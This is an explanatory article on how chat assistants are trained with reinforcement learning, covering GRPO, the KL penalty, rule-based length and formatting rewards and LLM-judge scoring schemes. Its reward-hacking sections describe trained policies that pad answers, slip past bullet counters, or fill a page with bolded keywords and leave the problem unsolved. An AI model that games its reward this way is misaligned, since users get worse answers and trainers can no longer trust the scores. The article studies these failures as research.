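# Combining LLM judges with length and formatting rules in the reinforcement learning of chat assistants

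## Why is a chat assistant trained on several reward signals?

A chat assistant is a language model trained to answer requests. It starts as a base model, which has learned from a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). A base model continues whatever text it gets. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B received the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with fragments about Jeb Bush, online gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, gave the name and the years in office in two sentences and stopped.

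A language model becomes a chat assistant through further training. In instruction fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, each answer gets a score called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward for a chat assistant often has several parts, with a program checking length and formatting and a second language model grading content and style.

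### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. A training step begins with a prompt, such as a request to explain to a ten-year-old how vaccines work, in fewer than 120 words and without bullet points. The policy writes several answers, called *rollouts*, which differ because it picks its tokens partly at random.

Every rollout then gets a reward. A *rule-based reward* comes from a program, such as a word counter that returns 1 for an answer under 120 words and 0 otherwise. A *reward model* is a language model trained on pairs of answers, with the preferred one marked, to score any answer with a single number. An *LLM judge* is a language model that evaluates an answer using written instructions and returns a grade, a preference, or the number of criteria met on a checklist (a rubric).

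The step ends with an update to the policy. A raw reward means little without a comparison, so the algorithm first computes each rollout's *advantage*, which is how much better or worse it scored than expected. It then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can change these probabilities.

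Algorithms differ in where the expectation comes from. The older PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a separate network, about as large as the policy, to predict it. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dropped that network and took the average reward of the rollouts for the same prompt instead. Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, was meant for mathematics, where they sampled 64 answers per question, but researchers now use it for chat as well. For rollout $i$ with reward $r_i$ the advantage is

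$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the rollouts for that one prompt.

If two rollouts have rewards of 0.8 and 0.4, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the advantages are +1 and −1. If the rewards are 0.61 and 0.59, the mean is the same and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are again +1 and −1. (Software that divides by n − 1 in the standard deviation gets ±0.71 both times.) With two rollouts, the formula keeps the order of the rewards but discards the size of the gap. In larger groups, the spacing affects the advantages, but only relative to the rest of the group. A judge's very slight preference, even an accidental one, can therefore cause as large an update as a strong preference would.

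If all the rollouts for a prompt get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this holds however many of the rollouts were wrong. A pass-or-fail word limit therefore gives the policy no direction when all the vaccine answers meet it or all miss it, but a judge's finer grades can.

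Basic GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If the clearest explanation of vaccines opens with a cheerful heading, training makes the heading more likely along with the explanation.

### The KL penalty

The policy was already a fairly good language model before reinforcement learning began, and a long chase after reward can spoil it. Lambert mentions repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters. The traditional protection is the *KL penalty*, a charge for drifting from the starting model. The quantity that training maximises becomes

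$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model and $\beta$ the price of drift. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. An answer that the policy now writes ten times as readily as the starting model did adds log 10, or about 2.3, to that average. At $\beta = 0.1$ such an answer costs 0.23 of reward. A larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to home.

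Training depends more on an accurate reward when there is no KL penalty, and sources disagree on whether trainers still use one. Lambert describes the penalty as part of most training on human preferences as of 2026. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for the GRPO tool in an open-source training library, sets $\beta$ to zero by default and describes omitting the penalty as common practice. The studies it cites for that choice mostly concern reasoning, but some recent work on chat also omits the penalty. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, left it out of their main runs because they saw no gain from it. In medical training, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also disables it and adds a length rule to the judge's reward, under which answers beyond 4,096 tokens lose reward steadily, up to half a point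 at the limit of 8,192.

### Why chat needs more than one score

In mathematics, a program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with the known solution and returning 1 or 0. Test suites can check code in a similar way. The vaccine question has no such check, because hundreds of different explanations would work and no reference text settles which is best. Lambert says there is no universally good reward function for chatbots.

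Training on checkable problems can improve a model's conversation, but in one experiment it helped much less than training on chat prompts. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on each kind of problem with the same algorithm (PPO) and number of prompts (5,000). They measured chat quality with AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model to compare answers with a baseline's and corrects for the effect of length. The model won 4.3% of comparisons before this training, 29.9% after training on mathematics with an answer checker, and 61.2% after training on chat prompts with a reward model.

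Training on mathematics therefore carries over to chat to some extent, but it falls well short of training on chat itself. Those two runs differ in both prompts and reward, but Yin and colleagues also changed the reward alone. In runs on general-knowledge questions, mostly scientific, replacing the checker with a reward model raised the win rate from 35.1% to 47.8%. On mathematics problems the same change added only 4.4 points, presumably because good solutions to a competition problem differ less from one another. One weakness is that a language model did all the grading, and the policies trained on a reward model wrote longer chat answers. However, the mathematics run still scored lower than the chat run (62.8% against 77.0%) on a second benchmark, with length and Markdown formatting discounted.

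Chat therefore needs a scorer that reads the answer, but a reader's overall verdict combines content, style, length and formatting. *Content* is whether the answer is correct, relevant and complete. *Style* is its manner. Lambert, for example, contrasts a blunt reply to someone panicking about a presentation with a warmer one that gives much the same advice. *Formatting* is the use of headings, lists, bold type and emojis. If a single number covers all four properties and the answers get longer, a designer cannot tell whether the scorer is rewarding the extra content or just the extra words. Separate scores let the designer see each property and decide how much to reward or penalize it.

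With several reward signals, each property can also go to the checker that handles it better. In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) call requirements on length, format and keywords *hard* constraints, which code can verify, and requirements on style and content *soft* constraints, which require understanding the text. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) divides the checks the same way. To test how much this division matters, Peng and colleagues used a benchmark in which the checker must pick which of two responses follows an instruction better. The table gives the share of correct picks, with the open-weight reasoning model QwQ-32B as judge.

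| Checker | Hard constraint broken | Soft constraint broken | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Judge only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Program for hard, judge for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Random guessing would get half of these right, so the low figures presumably count ties as failures. The judge was still especially poor on keywords and length, which Peng and colleagues attribute to language models' trouble with counting. The program was close to useless on style and content.

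Peng and colleagues then trained policies on the average of the program's score and the judge's. An early version of Tülu 3 rose from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, and removing either the program or the judge made the results notably worse. The training prompts carried about six constraints each, whereas a typical chat user asks a question and says nothing about the form of the answer. On AlpacaEval 2, which is closer to ordinary chat, the same policy rose from 7.9% to 22.0%, but a second policy, distilled from DeepSeek's R1, fell from 16.6% to 15.5%.

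Using a program for every check it can handle also saves compute. Counting words takes almost no compute, while a judge has to read every rollout. Liu and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per prompt and used four machines with eight graphics processors each to train the policy, and another four to run the judges that reason before they grade.

The division between program and judge is less clear than the table suggests. A program can count bullet points, but it cannot determine whether an answer should have had any. It can enforce a word limit set by the user, such as 120 words, but without one it can only enforce someone's guess about what readers like. Deciding whether an answer's length and layout suit the question still requires judgment.

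### Reward hacking

The Hugging Face documentation opens its guide to custom rewards with a demonstration function that returns the number of tokens in the answer. A policy trained on that function alone would earn more reward by writing longer and longer answers, without making them more informative. This is *reward hacking*, which means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the true objective has to get worse. Under either definition, reward hacking is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

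Reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that hacks its reward may score just as well on new prompts, because it has become better at earning the score, even though a higher score no longer means a better response.

Each kind of reward can be exploited in its own way. Reward models favor whatever surface features went along with approval in their training data, such as an authoritative tone. LLM judges have the blind spots of the model they are built on. Programs check only the properties they were written to measure. Combining these rewards can prevent some of the exploitation, but the total is still a proxy for what users want.

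The classic measurement of the effect is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). "True quality" means human opinion, which is expensive to collect in bulk, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the *gold* standard instead. They used its preferences between pairs of answers to train smaller *proxy* reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy from the GPT-3 family to answer general written instructions of the kind people give an assistant, using only the proxy's score for training and tracking the gold score separately.

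At first both scores rose. Then the gold score levelled off and fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score in reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the price of drift). A little calculus puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. By the same formula the whole gain is gone at $e$ times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence, if the curve holds that far out.

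Larger proxy reward models and more preference data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. The KL penalty made the gold score settle earlier, much as stopping the run early would, but did not raise the gold score reached at a given KL distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

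Their experiment used a single learned reward with no length or formatting rule, and its gold standard was itself an imperfect model. Later work has mostly refined their findings. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons on varied user prompts, to find how much optimization a given amount of data can safely support. The achievable gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence allowed. In their theory, each tenfold increase in data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. They tested the law by selecting or reweighting the starting model's answers, not by running full reinforcement learning, so it may not carry over exactly to GRPO.

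GPT-3 is long out of date, but Liu and colleagues (2026) and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found a curve of the same shape when an LLM judge supplied the reward. The judges in Liu and colleagues' study graded without reasoning first.

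## How are length and formatting scored by rule?

Trainers add length rules because policies trained on a quality score often write longer answers. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, chat answers averaged 466 tokens before reinforcement learning and 729 after training on chat prompts with a reward model. Part of the measured improvement came from length and Markdown, because discounting them lowered the Arena-Hard win rates of the policies trained on open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points.

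Counting tokens is easy, but it is harder to choose which tokens to count, what to compare the count with, and how fast the reward should fall.

### Length rules

The simplest rule is a pass-or-fail limit, like the 120-word check for the vaccine question. Answers of 121 and 500 words both get 0, so a policy that writes 500 words gets no reward for shortening its answers to 200. The rule also gives full marks to a one-word answer.

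A penalty for exceeding a fixed length suits a limit the user has set. As a general restraint, it does most harm where a question needs a long answer. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compared ordinary GRPO on mathematics with runs that penalized correct answers beyond a fixed length. On AIME 2024, a hard competition, accuracy was 41.0% with no limit, 34.8% with a limit of 8,000 tokens and 32.5% with a limit of 4,000. On the easier MATH500 problems, the three scores were 87.2%, 87.6% and 86.5%, although the two limits cut average output by half and three quarters respectively.

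A gentler rule lowers the reward in a straight line between a soft limit and a hard one. The best-known version comes from *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system that ByteDance and Tsinghua University built for mathematics. For an output of $\ell$ tokens the penalty is

$$R_{\text{length}} = -\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\ell - L_{\text{soft}}}{L_{\text{hard}} - L_{\text{soft}}},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

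where the clip keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. DAPO's soft limit was 16,384 tokens and its hard limit 20,480, so an output of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. Correct answers earn +1 and wrong ones −1 before the penalty. A correct answer at the hard limit therefore still gets 0, which is better than any wrong answer. If the scale had been 1 and 0, the long correct answer would only have tied with a short wrong one.

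*DAPO* addresses a problem with how truncated outputs are scored. Training software cuts off an output at the maximum length and usually penalizes it, so sound reasoning can score as a failure just because it was too long. Leaving truncated outputs out of the update raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. Adding the linear penalty at a later stage raised it from 38% to 41%. But on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, *VL Norm* (2025) found neither technique effective, and the linear penalty produced the shortest outputs, which limited exploration.

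Recent work still uses a penalty of the same shape. *ReSPO* (2026), also on mathematics, starts the penalty at 4,096 tokens and raises it to a full point at 8,192. The medical training mentioned earlier used the same two limits with half the maximum penalty. These limits are very loose for ordinary chat. An answer of 729 tokens, the average in Yin and colleagues' chat run, could grow more than fivefold before the penalty started, so the rule stops runaway outputs but doesn't discourage padding in answers of ordinary length.

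A band around a reference answer is much tighter. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, used one to train models to write step-by-step instructions. They divided the length of the answer by the length of a reference text to get a ratio $\rho$, gave full reward within 20% of the reference, and let the reward decay outside that band:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |\rho - 1| \le 0.2 \\ \exp\!\left(-5 \cdot \dfrac{|\rho - 1| - 0.2}{0.8}\right) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

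With a reference of 100 tokens, an answer of 80 to 120 tokens scores 1. An answer of 134 tokens scores 0.42, one of 153 scores 0.13, and one of 50 scores 0.15, so the rule discourages short answers as well. When a question needs a long answer, that answer isn't penalized if the reference is also long. The weakness is that every prompt needs a reference, which most chat prompts don't have, and the rule treats the reference's length as correct.

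Another solution is to put the target in the prompt. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, appended the instruction to think for $n$ tokens to mathematics problems, drawing $n$ at random between 100 and 4,000. The reward was

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n - \ell|$$

with $\alpha = 0.0003$. If the target is 1,000 tokens, a correct output of 2,000 gets 0.7 and a wrong one of exactly 1,000 gets 0. The balance tips when the output misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens, because a correct answer then earns less than a wrong one of the right length. With a very low target on a hard problem, the policy can therefore do better by giving up.

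Their second formula treats the target as a maximum and removes that temptation:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \operatorname{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n - \ell) + 0.5,\; 0,\; 1\big)$$

A wrong answer now gets 0 at any length. If $\alpha$ is again 0.0003, a correct answer gets 0.5 at the target length, 0.8 at 1,000 tokens under it and 0.2 at 1,000 tokens over it.

The policy missed its targets by an average of about 3% on mathematics, and by 20–40% on law-school, science and general-knowledge questions, which it was not trained on. The South Korean company Naver also used this method to train its reasoning model, with the exact rule for about 300 steps and the maximum rule for about 100, and targets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens (*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report*, 2025). A stated target works equally well for questions that need long or short answers, if the prompt writer knows how long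 the answer should be.

The last family compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt. In the formula that Li and colleagues give for Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, a correct rollout gets

$$0.5 - \frac{\ell - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

where the minimum and maximum run over the group. A wrong rollout gets the same value or 0, whichever is lower, so being short never earns it a bonus. Correct answers of 200, 300 and 600 tokens get 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5. Correct answers of 290, 300 and 310 tokens get 0.5, 0 and −0.5, although no reader would notice the difference.

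These relative rules should allow long answers to questions that need them, since all the rollouts for such a question will be long. But some rollout is always the shortest, so the policy is pushed to shorten its answers however short they already are. When Li and colleagues tried to train with the Kimi rule, training collapsed. They also tried a rule that penalizes correct answers according to how far they exceed the group's average length. At two strengths, it left accuracy on AIME 2024 at about 41% but cut accuracy on the easier MATH500 from 87.2% to 76.0% and 60.5%, whereas fixed limits had hurt accuracy on the hard problems.

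Li and colleagues propose multiplying the task reward by $1/(1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell})$, where $\ell$ is the answer's length and $\bar{\ell}$ is the group's average length. With $\alpha = 1$, an answer of average length keeps half its reward and one of twice that length keeps a third. Because the rule scales the task reward, shortening a bad answer gains little. With this rule, accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 44.0% with a third fewer tokens than plain GRPO used. They also tested it on general prompts with a learned reward, using Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. The reward was similar to plain GRPO's, while the answers stayed much shorter.

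Some policies drift toward answers that are too short. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, trained models to answer questions about images and found that the answers shrank, often becoming less correct. They penalized wrong answers that were shorter than the shortest correct one in the group, up to a cap. If the shortest correct rollout has 150 tokens, a wrong one of 100 tokens is penalized for being 50 tokens short, while a wrong one of 200 gets no extra penalty. Adding a penalty for long answers by default could make such a policy worse.

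### Which tokens count?

Many assistants write a chain of reasoning that the user never sees before the final answer. The rules in DAPO, ReSPO and L1 count both toward length, because they are meant to save compute or keep the output within the maximum length. Chang and colleagues count only the final answer.

In chat, it matters a great deal whether a length rule counts the reasoning as well as the answer. A policy can satisfy a rule that counts both by reasoning less and leaving a wordy answer unchanged. If the rule counts only the answer, the reasoning can grow without penalty. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA describes training a chat model with a learned judge of quality. Most of the growth in length during that training came from the reasoning. NVIDIA then compared each rollout with its group on both reasoning length and answer length, with a separate coefficient for each, and gave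 a bonus for brevity only to high-quality answers. Verbosity fell by 30%. This is better evidence for chat assistants than the mathematics runs, but it comes from a developer's account of its own product, and the reduction can't be credited to the length comparisons alone because the bonus was used alongside them.

### Formatting rules

Most formatting rules search the answer for a pattern. A common one requires the policy to put its reasoning between opening and closing tags. Gulhane and Indurthi, for instance, add reward for the right structure and subtract it for violations. ReSPO checks format and correctness in a single step. Its program looks for a boxed final answer near the end of the output and compares it with the known solution, so a correct result outside the box gets −1, the same as a wrong one.

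A program can easily check whether JSON, a format for structured data, is valid by trying to parse it. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano to produce JSON that follows a given template. Markdown has no equivalent check, because any text is a valid document under CommonMark, its main specification. An unclosed bold marker, for example, appears on the page as two asterisks. A reward for "valid Markdown" therefore consists of narrower tests, such as whether every code block is closed and every row of a table has the same number of cells.

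Limits on lists, headings and emojis work like limits on length. If an answer contains $n$ bullet points, the designer allows $k$ of them and each extra one costs $c$, the penalty is

$$R_{\text{bullets}} = -c \cdot \max(0,\, n - k)$$

If a rule allows five bullets and applies a penalty of 0.1 for each additional one, a response with nine bullets gets a penalty of 0.4. The penalty is the same whether the bullets break up a simple explanation or list the ingredients of a cake. A model can also easily avoid it by using numbered items or a series of one-line paragraphs that each open with a bold phrase, since a program that counts bullet marks will miss both.

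Policies learn rules like these quickly, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. In a small open experiment on grade-school mathematics, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct trained on 100 problems with instructions to wrap its final answer in a tag. When the reward depended only on the tag, compliance rose from 0.438 to 1.000 and accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. By step 20, compliance was already 0.967 and accuracy 0.060.

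The reverse happened in a second run that rewarded only accuracy, where accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.335 but compliance fell from 0.390 to 0.062. With a weight of 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on the tag, accuracy rose to 0.325 and compliance to 0.838. Each result comes from a single run of a very small model, and the experiment did not involve chat. The size of these losses may not carry over to larger models, but the experiment shows that a policy can lose a skill it already had when nothing in the reward depends on that skill.

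### Instructions that a program can check

The rules so far apply the designer's taste to every answer, but a program can also check whether an answer has the length and format a particular user requested. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the standard collection of such requests. It has 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction. Some instructions set a number of words, sentences, paragraphs or bullet points. Others require a title in double angle brackets, a minimum number of highlighted passages, an answer entirely in JSON, or no commas.

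Even these checks can go wrong. If the user asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the assistant puts the sentence in bold, a simple text comparison fails because of the asterisks. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report a loose score, which accepts an answer if it passes once asterisks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these are removed. But the loose check can wrongly accept an answer that is over a word limit, if removing its first line brings it under. In 2023, GPT-4's answers were fully correct on 76.9% of prompts under the strict check and 79.3% under the loose one. The choice of check would matter more in training, because the policy adapts to the checker's errors.

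High scores on IFEval turned out to be a poor predictor of how well models follow other instructions. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a test with 58 new types of instruction, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench, while models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval.

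The researchers then wrote 29 more types of instruction for training and used GRPO with a reward for each instruction that an answer satisfied. An 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, whose instructions it had never trained on. Within IFBench, scores on instructions about word choice rose from 7.0% to 48.1%, but scores on instructions about counting rose only from 45.3% to 53.1%.

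Several choices affected how well the training carried over:

- Putting up to five or six instructions in one prompt worked better than up to three, even though the IFEval prompts have at most three and the IFBench prompts at most two.
- Numbers had to cover the right range. A policy that practised on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than one that had seen those limits, while a range wider than the test's did as well as the test's own range or better.
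- Leaving out all the length instructions, or all the keyword ones, hurt IFEval scores most. Leaving out the formatting instructions, or those about capital letters, made almost no difference.

The last result suggests that a policy can learn to follow simple formatting requests from training on other rules, but needs training on length requests to follow those. Peng and colleagues trained on only five broad kinds of constraint and also saw gains on most of the IFEval types outside those five.

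The policy's answers got worse in the process. On AlpacaEval 2, the chat benchmark, the Tülu model's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to grade answers to the test prompts with the formal instructions removed, and it rated the model higher before the training than after. In one extreme example, the prompt posed a problem about the price of potted flowers and demanded at least 972 words, certain keywords and six highlighted passages. The policy left the problem unsolved and filled the page with repeated keywords in bold.

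When the researchers added a reward model's score for answers that had passed a check, the AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6. IFEval slipped to 86.1%, and IFBench, which tests unfamiliar instructions, fell to 30%, losing about three quarters of its earlier gain. These prompts were unusually demanding, and many of the instructions were artificial. A request only for a short answer constrains the content far less.

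### A length rule and a format rule beside a judge

Of these studies, How2Everything is the closest to an assistant's everyday work, and it includes runs with and without the length rule. Chang and colleagues extracted 351,000 procedures from web pages on 14 topics, from cooking to law. The policy receives a goal, a list of resources and a number of steps, and must write exactly that many steps, each in one concise sentence.

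The reward is the sum of three scores. An LLM judge compares the answer with the procedure from the web page and gives 1 if it finds no critical failure, meaning a fault that would keep the reader from reaching the goal. A program gives 1 if the steps are numbered consecutively from 1 and there are as many as the prompt requested. The third score is the length band described above. The judge is an open-weight, 8-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-5's verdicts. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 80.5% of 200 test cases.

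After the policies trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps, the same judge scored them on 7,000 separate procedures. The table gives the share of answers without a critical failure and the average answer length. The reference procedures average 97 tokens.

| Policy | Before training | Trained with the length reward | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.29% | 43.52% (98 tokens) | 54.41% (130 tokens) |
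| Qwen3-8B | 38.52% | 48.62% (97 tokens) | 67.00% (149 tokens) |

The length rule kept the trained policies' average length below 1.2 times the reference, the top of the free band. Without the rule, the smaller policy ended up at 1.34 times the reference, a length at which the rule would have deducted 0.58 of a point, more than half the value of a pass from the judge. Individual answers vary in length, so an average near the top of the band would have put many of them outside it.

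Removing the rule raised the judged score by 10.9 points for the smaller model and 18.4 for the larger. Chang and colleagues attribute this extra gain to verbosity because, in early experiments, scores could rise when they rewrote procedures in more words while trying to add no information. They also fitted a regression to the answers of seven models that had not had this training. With topic, number of steps and number of resources held constant, each additional percentage point of length relative to the reference was associated with about 1.5% higher odds of passing.

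That association is large enough to account for the whole difference. Starting from a score of 43.52%, it predicts about 56% when length increases from 1.01 to 1.34 times the reference, and the smaller policy scored 54.41%. The same calculation predicts about 68% for the larger policy, which scored 67.00%.

But the regression cannot distinguish padding from useful detail. Common failures in these procedures include missing times, quantities and temperatures. For example, the judge failed a slow-cooker recipe for glazed nuts that omitted the cooking times and did not say when to take off the lid. Adding these details would make the recipe work, but would also make it longer. Since the prompt fixes the number of steps, any extra words have to go inside the steps, where such details belong. A strict length rule may therefore have removed some good instructions along with the padding.

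Chang and colleagues used outside judges only on the runs with the length reward. In those runs, the smaller model improved by about 9.2 points when scored by either GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 13.2 when scored by the judge used in training. The runs without the length reward, which the researchers label preliminary, were scored only by the training judge. Given the rewriting experiment, some of their additional gain probably comes from verbosity, but the share is unknown. Outside judges could have helped to determine it. Shortening the 130-token answers without removing any facts, and then scoring them again, would give an estimate.

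## How does an open-weight model score answers during training?

To grade content or style, the training software sends the prompt and the answer to an LLM judge. The judge writes its verdict as text, sometimes after reasoning, and the software extracts a number. Since this happens for every rollout at every step, the form of the verdict affects how much compute the run uses as well as the quality of the reward.

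Many teams use an open-weight model as the judge, one whose parameters they can download and run on their own machines. Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are common choices. The judge can score each answer alone, compare answers, or check each answer against a list of criteria.

### A single score

In most of their runs, Liu and colleagues asked the judge to score answers with a whole number from 0 to 9. The grading instructions emphasized following the request precisely and being helpful, accurate and harmless.

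A ten-point scale is coarse, and Wolfe notes in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that judges may use only a small part of the scale they are given. If all eight rollouts for a prompt get a 7, the policy learns nothing from them.

The judge's internal numbers are finer than its printed grade. Before it writes the grade, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including each digit. Liu and colleagues used these probabilities to compute the expected score

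$$s = \sum_{x} x\, p(x)$$

where $x$ runs over the possible scores and $p(x)$ is the judge's probability for each, rescaled so that the probabilities of the valid scores add up to 1. Suppose the judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7, 30% of an 8 and 10% of a 6. Its expected score is 7.2. Another answer has the same 60% for a 7, but 10% for an 8 and 30% for a 6, so it gets 6.8. Both would have received a plain 7.

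The extra precision is useful only if the small differences mean something, since GRPO's normalization can magnify even accidental ones.

Averaging several sampled grades gives a similar result without access to the probabilities, but the judge has to run more times. Another refinement is to show the judge a reference answer, if the prompt has one.

### A comparison within the group

Instead of grading an answer on a scale, the judge can read two answers and pick the better one. To turn these picks into a reward, Liu and colleagues compared each rollout with all the others for the same prompt and used its win rate:

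$$r(y_i) = \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{1}[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j\,]$$

Here $G$ is the number of rollouts, and the bracket equals 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With four rollouts and consistent verdicts, the best answer wins all three of its matches and scores 1, while the others score 2/3, 1/3 and 0. After normalization the advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, however much the answers differ in quality.

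The average win rate in a group of answers is always one half, because every match has one winner and one loser. The training reward therefore stays flat even while the policy improves. Liu and colleagues had to compare the policy's answers with those of a fixed outside model, GPT-4o, to see any progress.

The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly with the number of rollouts, from 28 for eight rollouts to 120 for sixteen. For *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA sampled sixteen rollouts per prompt and arranged them in a circle, so that the judge compared each one only with the next, which took 16 comparisons. Each rollout appeared once in first position and once in second, which reduced the effect of any preference the judge had for a position.

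NVIDIA's judge gives both answers in a match a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, then ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). The reward is the average of an answer's scores from its two matches. If the two helpfulness scores in a match are equal, $3.5 - s_r$ is added to the first score and subtracted from the second, where $s_r$ is the ranking. For example, if both answers score 4 and the ranking is 3, their scores become 4.5 and 3.5. Because the ranking is a whole number, two answers that the judge found equally helpful always end up at least one point apart in that match.

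For the later model in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), NVIDIA went back to comparing every pair of answers to get a better training signal from the same kind of judge.

Two rollouts give only one pair to judge. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used this design for creative writing. Their judge read each pair in both orders, and they dropped the pair if the two verdicts cancelled out. They trained the policy by direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no numerical reward. It raises the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one.

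### A rubric

A rubric breaks the verdict into separate questions. Each criterion has a weight, and the judge decides only whether the criterion holds for the answer. Criteria with a negative weight describe faults. In the version of Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

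where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. An answer earns points for each good property it has and each fault it avoids, and the total always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the policy answers the vaccine question like this: "Great question! Your body has guards that hunt for germs. A vaccine gives them a 'wanted' poster of one germ, so you're ready if the real one turns up. The guards make antibodies and remember that germ for years." A short rubric for style and tone might score it as follows.

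| Criterion | Weight | Does it hold? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the process to something from everyday life | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Explains in plain words every medical term it uses | +3 | No ("antibodies") | 0 |
| Addresses the reader as "you" | +1 | Yes | 1 |
| Uses baby talk | −2 | No | 2 |
| Opens by praising the question | −1 | Yes | 0 |

The answer gets 6 of 10 points, or a reward of 0.6. Dropping the opening compliment would raise the reward to 0.7, and explaining "antibodies" as well would raise it to 1.

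A blank answer would also get 0.6 from a judge that applies the rubric literally, because it contains no baby talk, compliments or unexplained medical terms. A style rubric therefore needs at least one criterion that requires the answer to respond to the user's question. The points for avoiding faults affect training less than their size suggests, though, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score. If every rollout in the group avoids baby talk, the 0.2 that each gets for it cancels out.

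Negative criteria are easy to misread. For the fault "Is overly verbose", the right verdict on a good, concise answer is "not met". Mahmoud and colleagues explain this with worked examples in their grading instructions, because a judge that uses "met" to mean "fine" would reverse the reward. They also instruct the judge to mark a criterion with several parts as met only if every part is met, unless the parts are just examples introduced by words like "such as".

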